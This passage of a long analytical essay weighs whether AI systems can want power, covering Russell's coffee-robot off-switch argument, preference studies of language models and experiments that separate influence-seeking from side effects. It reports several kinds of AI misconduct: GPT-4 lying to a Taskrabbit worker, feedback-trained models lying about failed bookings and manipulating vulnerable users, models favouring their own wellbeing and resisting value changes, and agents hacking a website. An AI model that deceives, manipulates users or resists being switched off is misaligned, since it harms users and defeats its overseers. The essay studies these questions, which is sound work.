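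Dennett's account contradicts Searle's premise but doesn't refute it. Searle could answer that people also find it convenient to say that a plant wants light. Dennett and Searle disagree about what a desire is, and no experiment on an AI system could settle that. Dennett's notion is more useful to someone worried about a takeover. If a machine behaves in every situation as though it wanted control of the power grid, knowing that it has no real desires won't help the engineers trying to stop it.

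Functional accounts of desire require more than Dennett's does. On these accounts, a desire is an inner state that combines with information about the surroundings to produce behaviour that tends to bring about a particular result. If a chess program looked up every move in an immense table prepared in advance, its opponents could predict it as well as any other strong player, but it would have no inner state that functioned as a desire to win. A robot vacuum cleaner that registers a low battery, consults its map and drives back to its charger does have a state of roughly this kind. Many people find it absurd to attribute a desire to a vacuum cleaner, so some functional accounts also require flexibility or learning. None of them requires consciousness, so they all conflict with Searle's view. They leave open which AI systems have the right inner states, and answering that requires looking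 inside the systems.

### Needs and evolved drives

A different defence of the third premise starts from the needs of living things. An animal that stops eating dies, so food matters to it. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in the 1960s that this constant need to keep itself going gives an organism a concern for its own existence. A program has no comparable need, since somebody can stop it and restart it days later with nothing lost.

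The argument from needs plausibly explains why desires exist, but it is weaker as an account of what a desire is. People want many things they don't need, and a hunger striker acts on a desire that conflicts with the need for food. On a functional account, a state counts as a desire because of what it leads its holder to do, whatever its origin. The argument may be stronger on the question of whether anything can be good or bad for a machine.

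Zador and LeCun make a narrower claim about the desire for power. Their Scientific American essay compares intelligence to horns, which help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. They point out that female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance. They suggest that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who likewise accuses pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Pinker sees intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal that comes from somewhere else.

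Dennett's account does not answer Pinker, Zador and LeCun, who can agree that a chess program wants to win but doubt that it wants to rule. Their evidence about animals is fairly persuasive. Female elephants are intelligent but show no will to dominate, which suggests that intelligence alone does not produce one. However, this evidence counts only against the view that machines will want power for its own sake.

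The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, extends the evolutionary argument to goals in general. He thinks people confuse two meanings of the word "goal". Evolved creatures have drives that persist in every context and come with a deep impulse towards self-preservation, whereas programmed goals are narrow and apply only in certain contexts. He applies the same idea to deception. A moth whose wings mimic something else does not know what it is doing, but its genes spread if the trick works. Boudry thinks a chatbot that misleads someone only appears to deceive, because it gains nothing by it.

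This understates how much success affects what spreads, since developers who train on users' ratings can end up favouring misleading answers. Boudry would call this domestication, because people do the selecting. He says present systems "just sit there impassively" until someone asks them for something. That describes a chatbot better than it does Luna, the agent that hired staff and ordered stock for a shop after one broad instruction. He also accepts that evolution in the wild could eventually produce systems with an instinct for self-preservation, and would ban the release of AI agents that copy themselves.

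People do read human drives into machines. In the *Quanta Magazine* essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter argues that tales of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. She begins with a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on *The Daily Show*. Harari said that when OpenAI tested its model GPT-4 on the distorted letters that websites use to keep out robots, the model asked a worker on the website Taskrabbit to solve the puzzle and claimed to have a vision impairment. The audience gasped, but Gefter calls Harari's account "wildly misleading".

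Even Harari's version of the story doesn't involve a will to survive or a wish to manipulate anyone for its own sake. GPT-4 had a puzzle to solve, and giving a false answer helped it do that. If there is a reason for concern here, it is that a system with an ordinary task may find a harmful way to complete it, which requires neither biological needs nor an evolved drive.

### Russell's coffee robot

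Stuart Russell made this point in a 2019 Facebook discussion, after LeCun posted the Scientific American essay there. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best plan then includes pressing the button, however unlikely the human is to interfere. Russell wrote that the robot needs no hatred or survival instinct, "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

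Let the coffee be worth 1, and let $p$ be the chance that the human switches the robot off before it finishes. The robot can expect $1 - p$ if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so pressing is better whenever $p$ is above zero.

Zador replied that Russell had assumed attacking people carried no risk, although they might retaliate. LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would leave out a safeguard. Adding either the risk of retaliation or a safeguard can change the answer.

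| | Expected value of leaving the button alone | Expected value of pressing it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1% chance of being switched off** | 0.99 | 1.00 | press |
| **The same, but a 5% chance that others stop a robot that presses** | 0.99 | 0.95 | leave alone |
| **The same as the first row, but a penalty of 0.5 for pressing** | 0.99 | 0.50 | leave alone |
| **The same penalty, but a 60% chance of being switched off** | 0.40 | 0.50 | press |

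LeCun is right that the toy problem is easy to fix, because a designer could rule out pressing by making the penalty larger than the value of the coffee. But a penalty covers only what the designer thought of. Zador himself suggested that an all-powerful robot could protect its off switch with a force field without harming anybody. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid, and a penalty for harming people would not prevent it. Another participant, Richard Mallah, said there were too many such exceptions for anyone to list them all.

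LeCun also observed that the robot loses its reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. This is true of any task that ends, but not of another participant's example, an instruction to make as much money as possible on the stock market. LeCun's argument from orangutans is less convincing. He wrote that if animals readily adopted power as a means to other ends, solitary animals like orangutans would try to dominate one another. But an orangutan that finds its own fruit has little use for power over other orangutans, so it would not try to dominate them if animals pursued power only where it was useful.

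The coffee robot example refutes the claim that machines cannot seek power because they lack evolved drives. It does not refute what Zador and LeCun say about wanting power for its own sake, since the robot has no use for power once it has delivered the coffee. Nor does it refute Searle's position, because he could deny that the robot desires coffee. But the same calculation works for a device that compares two numbers and picks the larger, so Searle would have to accept that something without desires can have a purely arithmetical reason to disable people. He could still refuse to call this seeking power, but he would need another name for it, and people would have just as much reason to guard against it.

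By the end of the discussion, hardly anyone was arguing about desire. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said the dispute was about whether people could give machines the right objectives. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of success, but that Russell would not. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks when the side effects became clear. Russell took this as proof that a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The example partly supports both men, since Facebook made the mistake but was able to correct it.

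Russell's reasoning depends on the robot having a fixed objective and choosing whatever best serves it. Researchers have since proved general results about which objectives make power useful. Arepo (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that the underlying idea is too vague to predict much. LeCun's remaining objection was that existing systems were not like the robot. He said that developers train them to meet an objective, but that the systems then carry out their tasks without regard to it. AI agents have become far more autonomous since 2019, but it is still open to question whether a language model pursues any outcome consistently enough for Russell's argument to apply.

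### Whether language models have stable preferences

A model trained to continue text can speak as a pirate in one conversation and as a monk in the next. *Power seeking agents will likely be developed* argues that today's leading models still mostly simulate characters in this way, and that this protects against power-seeking because a character's apparent wishes last only as long as the model plays it. If models did nothing else, Dennett's method would work poorly on the model itself, though it might work well on the characters it simulates.

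Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for something more lasting. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 language models again and again which of two outcomes they would prefer. They then tried to explain each model's answers by a single scale of value, or utility. In their method, every outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$, and the probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is

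$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Suppose the parrot has an average utility of 1.0 and a spread of 0.6, while a kayak has 0.4 and 0.8. The fraction is then 0.6/1 = 0.6, and the model should choose the parrot about 73% of the time. If no set of averages and spreads fits the answers, the model has no consistent scale.

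The fit improved as models grew. Larger models also rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring the parrot to the kayak, the kayak to a bicycle and the bicycle to the parrot. Choosing by coin toss would produce circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models had them in under 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

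Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which somebody had changed their values. Models of all sizes moderately favoured outcomes that gave an AI more power without force. More capable models were more opposed to power gained by force, with a few exceptions. Mazeika and colleagues say these results don't show that present models actively resist people who try to change them.

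They also found that a simple statistical tool could recover much of this scale from the numbers inside the larger models. On a functional account, that is better evidence of desire than the answers alone, but a network can contain information that doesn't affect its behavior.

A preference that shows up only in a questionnaire would be a poor candidate for a desire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these preferences motivate models to act. They first repeated the questionnaire with seven models and found consistent rankings, which predicted 94.4% of the choices they had held back. Then they had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome, which the model had ranked high or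 low. Three AI judges compared the entries without knowing about the outcomes.

| Comparison | How often judges chose the first version (95% range) |
|---|---|
| **Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low** | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) |
| **Urging the model to do well, against not urging it** | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) |
| **Calling the model "world-class", against "skilled"** | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) |
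| **Outcome that is plainly harmful, against no outcome** | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) |

Preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work, even when the prize was saving 1,000 lives. The other rows show that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges could tell the difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the questionnaires do not identify "desires" that motivate models the way similar preferences would motivate an animal.

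That conclusion is reasonable for effort, but it may not extend to everything a model does. A good translator also works equally hard for clients she likes and clients she doesn't. The models may also have had no reason to believe in the sponsor. A plea to do well is an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effect on the quality of their work.

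Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models from ten providers pairs of tasks and made each model start on the one it chose, so that its choices had consequences. In one experiment, models chose between doing a task a certain number of times and doing it twice as many times. They were more inclined to pick the shorter version when the task was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors, even when both kinds of task involved the same amount of text. This pattern was stronger in more capable models. It is hard to see why a company would train for this preference, since customers buy AI partly to do tedious work.

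In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and the researchers scored the questions the way chess federations rate players. A question scored 310 points lower if the asker was likely to find an honest answer unwelcome, which means a model would choose it over an otherwise similar question only about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues consider this a hidden form of flattery. A chatbot with this tendency could affect what people learn about themselves without trying to gain influence over them.

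Nearly every model preferred the same category of questions to all others. To create it, the researchers let the models write freely, then wrote questions that would call for such answers. The paper describes this as a preference for "leisure", but it may only show that models choose to write what they were already most likely to write. When the researchers gave models tools and free time, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. These activities are harmless, but each session lasted at most ten turns, which gave the models little time to discover that power might be useful.

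Consistency again rose with capability. Across the 20 models, the correlation between a capability score and the rate of circular choices among questions was −0.67. Some models, however, tended to choose an option based on whether it came first or second. With the most biased of these models excluded, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and −0.25 for a separate set of professional tasks. The weaker correlation could easily be due to chance.

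Other tests give less clear evidence of stable preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found that models rarely made circular economic choices, but that estimates of their preferences varied almost fourfold between model families. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which six models judged, for instance, how much a particular person would pay for a flight or an apartment. No single scale of value could reproduce the answers. The models were estimating someone else's wishes, which weakens the evidence against their having stable preferences of their own. People are also bad at putting exact prices on what their friends like.

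Together these studies are strong evidence that language models have something like preferences. The models choose some things over others, often consistently, and sometimes in ways their developers had no evident reason to want. Under a broad functional definition, this could count as a minimal kind of desire. It still falls well short of the behavior of Russell's robot, which pursues one result by whatever means work. The findings also don't bear on Searle's premise, and Wang and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether models have experiences.

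### Power-seeking that serves no plan

Training might also give a model a tendency to gain power that does not depend on any further goal. Alex Turner, who publishes as TurnTrout, argued that many tasks involve gaining power, such as money or computing time. If training rewards a system for finishing these tasks, it also rewards the power-seeking steps, which may become a habit. Turner imagines an AI that keeps reserving a little more computing time than it needs "just in case". It has no secret long-term goal, and no single reservation looks suspicious. The trainer cannot tell from the reward whether the AI acquired the extra resources for the user's task or out of a general tendency, because both produce the same action.

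The writer Gwern, in a comment on TurnTrout, could not see how this differed from the idea that power is useful for most goals. An outsider watching a single action may see no difference, but the two ideas predict different behaviour when power stops being useful. Russell's robot would leave the button alone if pressing it could not help with the coffee, whereas a system with Turner's habit would keep reserving computers for a job it had already finished.

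Taylor (2026) warns in *Misguided power-seeking* that training by reward, together with the characters that models learn to play, could produce power-seeking tendencies that serve no further goal. Present models can also be excellent at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as breaking into computers, but poor at judging whether a step helps a larger plan. Such a model might competently carry out dangerous steps in a plan that had no chance of working. Taylor expects this risk to arrive earlier than the one most accounts of AI takeover describe, in which a system seeks power rationally, because it has a reasonable chance of success.

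If Turner and Taylor are right, Zador and LeCun were wrong to assume that a drive for power has to come from natural selection, because training also strengthens whatever behaviour succeeds. Zador and LeCun's argument would still show that intelligence alone does not produce such a drive. The argument from lack of desire would also need a new first premise. Someone who pockets hotel soap out of habit may neither value the soap nor have a use for it, and a machine might acquire control over computers or accounts in the same way. Whether this counts as seeking power depends partly on how the term is defined, but such a system would take whatever control it could get, even when it didn't need it for anything it was trying to do.

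It is uncertain how likely training is to have this effect. *Power seeking agents will likely be developed* predicts that rewarding models for success over long tasks will turn imitators into systems that choose actions for their results. That would create the kind of power-seeking Russell describes, and it might also strengthen the habits Turner describes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and notes that discussion of the subject has so far relied mostly on qualitative arguments.

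## How to tell a system that seeks influence from one that merely gains it

Researchers can test whether a system seeks influence by arranging things so that its behaviour no longer brings it influence, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If it does, the system was behaving that way at least partly because of the influence. If it doesn't, the influence was probably a by-product. People who disagree about whether machines can want anything can still agree on this test.

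The scheduling program tries out formats, delays and warnings and keeps whichever ones lead customers to renew. If every customer signed an unbreakable ten-year contract, warnings would no longer affect renewals, and the program would stop favouring them. A rival program that happens to store its records in an unusual format would keep using that format. Both programs make it hard for customers to leave, but only the first does so because this gets them to renew.

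### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that customers had become less sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as a valve does, but it isn't there because it stops the water, and it would not change if the pipe were wider.

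The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can head left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and otherwise on the left. Heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and heading left with probability 0.30. If the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips three-quarters of the time, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that has learned about this change will head left instead, which shows that it was choosing its direction because of where it would end up.

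A further experiment can test whether a system wants power as an end or only as a means. Suppose someone hands out the cheese at random, wherever the mouse stands. The mouse then has no reason to care about the ice, so its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese. Likewise, a system that wanted power only as a means would stop pursuing it once power no longer helped with anything else. A system that wanted power for its own sake would keep pursuing it and look for another route if the usual one failed. A system that merely had a habit of reserving extra computers might keep sending the same requests even after they stopped working.

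*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) reverses the experiment by guaranteeing an outcome instead of taking it away. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it.

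### Whether the system adapts or its training does

If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn the heater on whenever the room got cold. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count a thermostat as an agent, although it has a functional goal. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent.

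They treat most products of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error with rewards, the same way. Once training ends, the program's rules are fixed, and it would behave differently only if somebody retrained it in a changed environment. Their definition counts the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished program.

A system can aim at something other than what its training rewarded. CoinRun is a video game in which the player collects a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. Researchers trained a program on such levels and then put the coin right in front of it. The program ignored the coin and ran to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for the program's behaviour, even though training had rewarded only that. A program trained with coins in many places did go after the coin.

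Anyone who suspects an AI system of seeking influence should therefore experiment on both the finished system and its training. The right precautions depend on the results, because a system that adapts while in use may find a way around a new safeguard within hours, while one that adapts only through training cannot respond until somebody retrains it.

### Diagrams of incentives

Designers can look for some of these problems before building anything. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each thing to whatever it directly affects. A square marks the system's decision, and a diamond marks its utility, the score it is supposed to maximise.

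A system has an instrumental control incentive over something, such as a user's opinions, if its influence on that thing makes a difference to its score. Let $U$ be the score and $X$ the user's opinions. There is an incentive if, for every best way of deciding, some alternative decision $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid o]$$

where $o$ is what the system observes before it decides, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance. $U_{X_d}$ is the score the system would get if it acted as usual but the opinions were those that decision $d$ would have produced.

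Everitt and colleagues proved that, whatever the numbers, such an incentive requires a path of arrows in the diagram from the decision, through $X$, to the score. When that path exists, some sets of numbers produce the incentive, but those in a given case may not. A diagram is therefore more useful for ruling incentives out than for establishing them.

The leading example is a system that recommends posts. Its designers want clicks, but they don't want it to get them by making people's opinions more extreme. Suppose it can show calm posts, which don't change opinions, or angry ones, which make readers angrier. Two users, Mia and Tom, would click on the following numbers of posts out of 100.

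| | Calm posts | Angry posts, if opinions stayed the same | Angry posts, including their effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mia** | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| **Tom** | 50 | 55 | 70 |

If the score is the number of real clicks, the system shows Mia angry posts, because they get 70 clicks and calm posts get 50. To check whether it has an incentive to change her opinions, we can calculate the score for angry posts if Mia had the opinions she would have had after calm ones. The score falls from 70 to 40, so the system gains by changing her opinions. If her opinions could not change, it would show her calm posts.

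Everitt and colleagues propose a different score, the number of clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's *original* opinions. The system can no longer raise its score by changing those opinions. Mia now gets calm posts, because the model predicts 50 clicks on those and only 40 on angry ones. Tom still gets angry posts, because he already liked them slightly better. They make him angrier, and he ends up clicking on 70, although the system's score counts only 55. It would have shown him the same posts even if nothing could change his mind.

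The system has therefore stopped seeking influence over opinions but still influences them. Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude side effects like this one from their concept. A designer who wanted to protect Tom would have to limit the effect itself, for example by capping the number of angry posts.

The new score also depends on the data the prediction model learned from. If it learned from records of people who had already read angry posts for weeks, it would predict 70 clicks for Mia, and she would get angry posts again. Everitt and colleagues warn against this and suggest training the model on posts offered one at a time. Kenton and colleagues point out that the original diagram looks the same in both cases, so they add a second layer showing how each part came to work as it does. If people reacted differently to what they read, the records would change, which would change the predictions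 and then the recommendations. By their definition, the system is therefore still influencing people in a goal-directed way.

### Training that uncovers a hidden incentive

A system can also have an incentive without responding to it. For example, a recommender trained only on the current click cannot learn that today's post affects tomorrow's clicks. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls such an incentive hidden, and tests whether changing the training method can make a system respond to it even when the scoring stays the same.

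One of their experiments is a game that a program plays against its own previous move.

| Points this round | Program cooperated last round | Program defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| **Defects now** | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Cooperates now** | 0 | −1 |

A program that cooperates loses half a point now but gains an extra point in the next round. Because the program was set to learn only from the current round, it should defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

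They then used population-based training, in which many copies of a program learn side by side and the worst-scoring 20% are regularly replaced with copies of the best-scoring 20%. With large populations, the programs often cooperated. Each copy still learned only from the current round, but the replacement step spread the cooperators because a program that always cooperates gets 0 points a round, while one that always defects gets −0.5. By Kenton's definition, the selection process was the agent, and it produced programs that invested in the future even though their own learning did not take future rounds into account.

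Systems also failed without selection. Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, with no copying. When a program mostly repeats its last move, cooperation usually earns 0 and defection usually earns −0.5, so the program's estimates can wrongly favor cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site over 20 runs, in which users grew more interested in topics they saw and visited more often when they liked what they saw. Compared with ordinary training, population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Among less accurate ones, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, so a safety test on a weak system can give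 false reassurance about a stronger one.

The proposed remedy was to keep moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that a program that invested in one copy would not be there to collect the reward. In the game, this brought cooperation down to nearly the ordinary level in most cases, though it stayed as high as 20% in one setting. It did not work well on the simulated news site.

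These were very small programs in artificial worlds. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes another simulation from the same period, in which a Q-learning recommender learned to polarise users early because this made their later clicks more dependable.

### Language models trained on approval

Later experiments found a similar effect in language models. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to be safe, became manipulative within a few rounds of training. After failing to book a trip, it claimed to have succeeded or tried to talk the user out of going. It also encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, if they rewarded encouragement.

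The researchers then made only some of the simulated users responsive to manipulation. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while giving the rest appropriate advice. This comes close to the experiment of taking the influence away, since the model behaved differently with users on whom manipulation would not work.

However, the vulnerable users' descriptions also differed, hinting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the finished model may have been responding to those hints. If so, it might go on flattering a gullible-sounding person who had begun to punish flattery. The experiment clearly shows that training adapted to where manipulation was rewarded, but it doesn't show that the finished model would adapt if the rewards changed.

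An auditor could easily miss the problem, because the manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Filtering out bad conversations during training helped in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

Research from 2025 and 2026 has focused more on how such training affects an audience. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which studies models that compete for the approval of simulated audiences, warns that their output could gradually shape the preferences people use to judge it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a similar loop that can occur without manipulation. Models learn people's opinions and repeat them back, people become more confident in those opinions, and the next models learn from the result. A model in this loop can have a lot of influence without any of its answers depending on that influence.

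A system's attempts to influence people can also be unrelated to how much it influences them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) found no correlation between the manipulative strategies used in conversations and how far people's beliefs moved. Software that detects manipulation is therefore a poor guide to a chatbot's influence, and an auditor would need to measure the effect separately, as performative power does.

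### Pricing algorithms that learn to charge more

Pricing software is a difficult case, because the same high price can come from a program that steers its competitors or from one that doesn't. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let Q-learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs consistently learned to charge more than competition would normally allow, although they could not communicate. If one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while, then gradually returned to high ones.

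Suppose a price cut would earn a firm an extra €100 today, but its rival's response would cost it €30 on each of the next five days. The cut loses €50 overall, so a pricing program that has learned this keeps its price high. If the rival's price could no longer respond, the cut would gain €100, and with further training the program would learn to make it. The program therefore keeps its price high because of how a cut would affect the rival. In this functional sense, the learning process seeks influence over the rival as a means to profit.

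Other programs reach high prices with no such strategy. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies simple software that estimates how demand depends on price and then picks the most profitable price. It finds high prices "without any punishment logic or learned threats", and cites earlier work in which they arose because firms' price experiments happened to coincide. Suppose a petrol station loses 100 customers if it raises its price alone, but only 20 if the station opposite does the same. If both happen to raise their prices together, software that ignores the competitor will estimate that customers barely respond to price, and will charge more. The software would do this even if its price had no effect on the other station.

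Evidence from real markets shows the effect more clearly than its cause. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In a 2020 version of the study, margins rose only at stations that had competitors. Where two stations competed, margins stayed the same if one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did, according to Assad and colleagues' working paper. (A margin is the gap between price and cost, so prices rose by less than 28%.)

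Margins did not rise at stations without competitors, which suggests that the software was not simply better at judging what drivers would pay. The higher margins came from two programs reacting to each other or to the same conditions. The programs may have been punishing each other's price cuts, or they may have made mistakes that happened to coincide. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) cites an estimate that pricing algorithms raised prices by 10% at large online retailers, but that estimate doesn't show which explanation is right either.

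*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) argues that the high prices Q-learning produces in simulations depend on technical details and can disappear if the programs experiment enough. It also says there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested several standard learning methods in a market where the cheaper of two identical products wins every sale. In 25 of 28 pairings, prices ended up close to the competitive level.

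Language models were less predictable. When they set a price every period and could see their rival's recent prices, two of them could keep prices high. When they instead chose a range of prices every 25 periods, based on a summary of their own profits, prices moved towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues also note that a model may pass up a profitable price cut because it predicts that the rival will respond with lower prices later. Doing so is closer to seeking influence than anything in the petrol station example, and it requires no further training. But whether it happens depends on how a firm sets the model up, so examining the model alone would not show whether it will.

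The distinction matters in law. In the United States, collusion requires an agreement, so high prices set by programs that never communicate are generally legal, according to *Learning to Charge More* (2025). The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed identifying collusion by strategies of reward and punishment instead. That test would cover Calvano's programs but miss the software that misjudges demand. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that customers can pay high algorithmic prices even without collusion.

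### A virus, a thermostat, Lem's box and an AI agent

The same experiments give different answers for four systems that all affect people's lives.

| | Does it adapt by itself? | Does the process behind it adapt? | Does it seek influence over people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Virus** | no | yes, through natural selection | no |
| **Thermostat** | no | yes, through its designers | no |
| **Lem's black box** | yes | yes, through its builders | only if it acts to weaken the board |
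| **Language-model agent** | often | yes, through training | depends on the agent and the task |

If everyone wore perfect masks, coughing would no longer spread a virus, but infected people would still cough. Over many generations, natural selection would stop favoring variants that cause coughing, but the virus already in a patient's lungs would not adjust to the masks. A virus can still have enormous influence, as it did in 2020, when governments around the world closed schools and borders because of COVID-19.

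Lem's box keeps learning while it governs, so it would drop a measure that stopped affecting living standards. To test whether it also seeks power over the board, its owners could make the board equally attentive every day of the year. If the box had been publishing its plans on public holidays because fewer people objected then, it would no longer have that reason to do so.

A language-model agent can adapt without retraining, because it responds to what it reads. Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and it gave hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user said "banana" without prompting, but continued when the user said "apple".

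Developers could test for power-seeking by changing what access an agent starts with and whether more access would help. If an agent tidying a customer database gives itself administrator access, for example, they could repeat the job once with that access already granted and once with the access made useless. An agent that takes the access only when it speeds up the work is using it as a means to finish the job. If it takes the access even when it doesn't help, it has either a habit or a more worrying goal.

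Such experiments need to cover the agent's surroundings too. *Math for AI safety* (2026) mentions a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face. They got the goal from another agent, so testing each agent alone might not have revealed it.

### Where the experiments can mislead

Changing one fact about a situation can change others. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Ward's method, applied mechanically, implies that GPT-4 had wanted the user to learn to make explosives. A more likely explanation, which Ward and colleagues discuss, is that the added sentence led the model to recognize what it was translating. Similarly, an agent that behaves well when its access is useless may have detected that the task looks artificial.

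The experiment can also miss an incentive when several incentives favor the same action. If the system is scored on real clicks, it shows Tom angry posts whether or not his opinions can change, because he already likes them. The system still gains 15 clicks from changing his mind, and it might do more to change the mind of a user who was harder to please.

What counts as a goal depends on what the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues show that if a diagram leaves out what a system is really maximising, whatever directly causes the missing item will appear to be the goal. For example, if a diagram of a video site leaves out advertising income, viewing time could look like the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement only reflects how well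 a chosen model fits the system.

An observer has to choose how to describe an agent, but some of the findings do not depend on that choice. Two observers who disagree about an agent's goals can still agree that it takes administrator access when that helps with its task and leaves it alone otherwise, and they can plan safeguards accordingly.

The practical obstacles are greater. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the conditions for identifying an agent's goal from its behaviour. Observers must see everything relevant and be able to change the environment, and the agent must pursue its goal perfectly, even in new situations. None of these conditions holds for a recommender with a billion users, whose opinions nobody can keep constant. Its operator could at least run trials on a small group, but outsiders usually can't.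 The economists who studied German petrol stations did not know which ones had bought the software, and had to infer it from sudden changes in how the stations set their prices.

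## What instrumental convergence assumes about desire

An AI agent that takes administrator access only to speed up its work is using that access as a means. If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, agents with very different goals could seek power in the same way, without caring about power itself. Russell's coffee robot, for example, would disable a human to get the coffee. But the thesis assumes a good deal about the machine, and several philosophers doubt that it implies anything as drastic as a takeover.

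### From a chess robot to a takeover

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early and influential version of the argument in 2008. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes its opening example, a chess-playing robot. Omohundro predicted that unless its designers took special care, the robot would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The robot can't win games while it is turned off, and extra computers would help it look more moves ahead.

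Omohundro used "drives" to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", not feelings like hunger or fear. He thought these tendencies came from having a goal at all. His list includes improving oneself, protecting oneself, acquiring resources and preserving one's goal.

Nick Bostrom stated the thesis more generally in 2012. He argued that certain things would make an agent more likely to succeed "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His examples were survival, keeping the same goals, thinking better, perfecting technology and gaining resources. Later writers have mostly treated these as forms of power.

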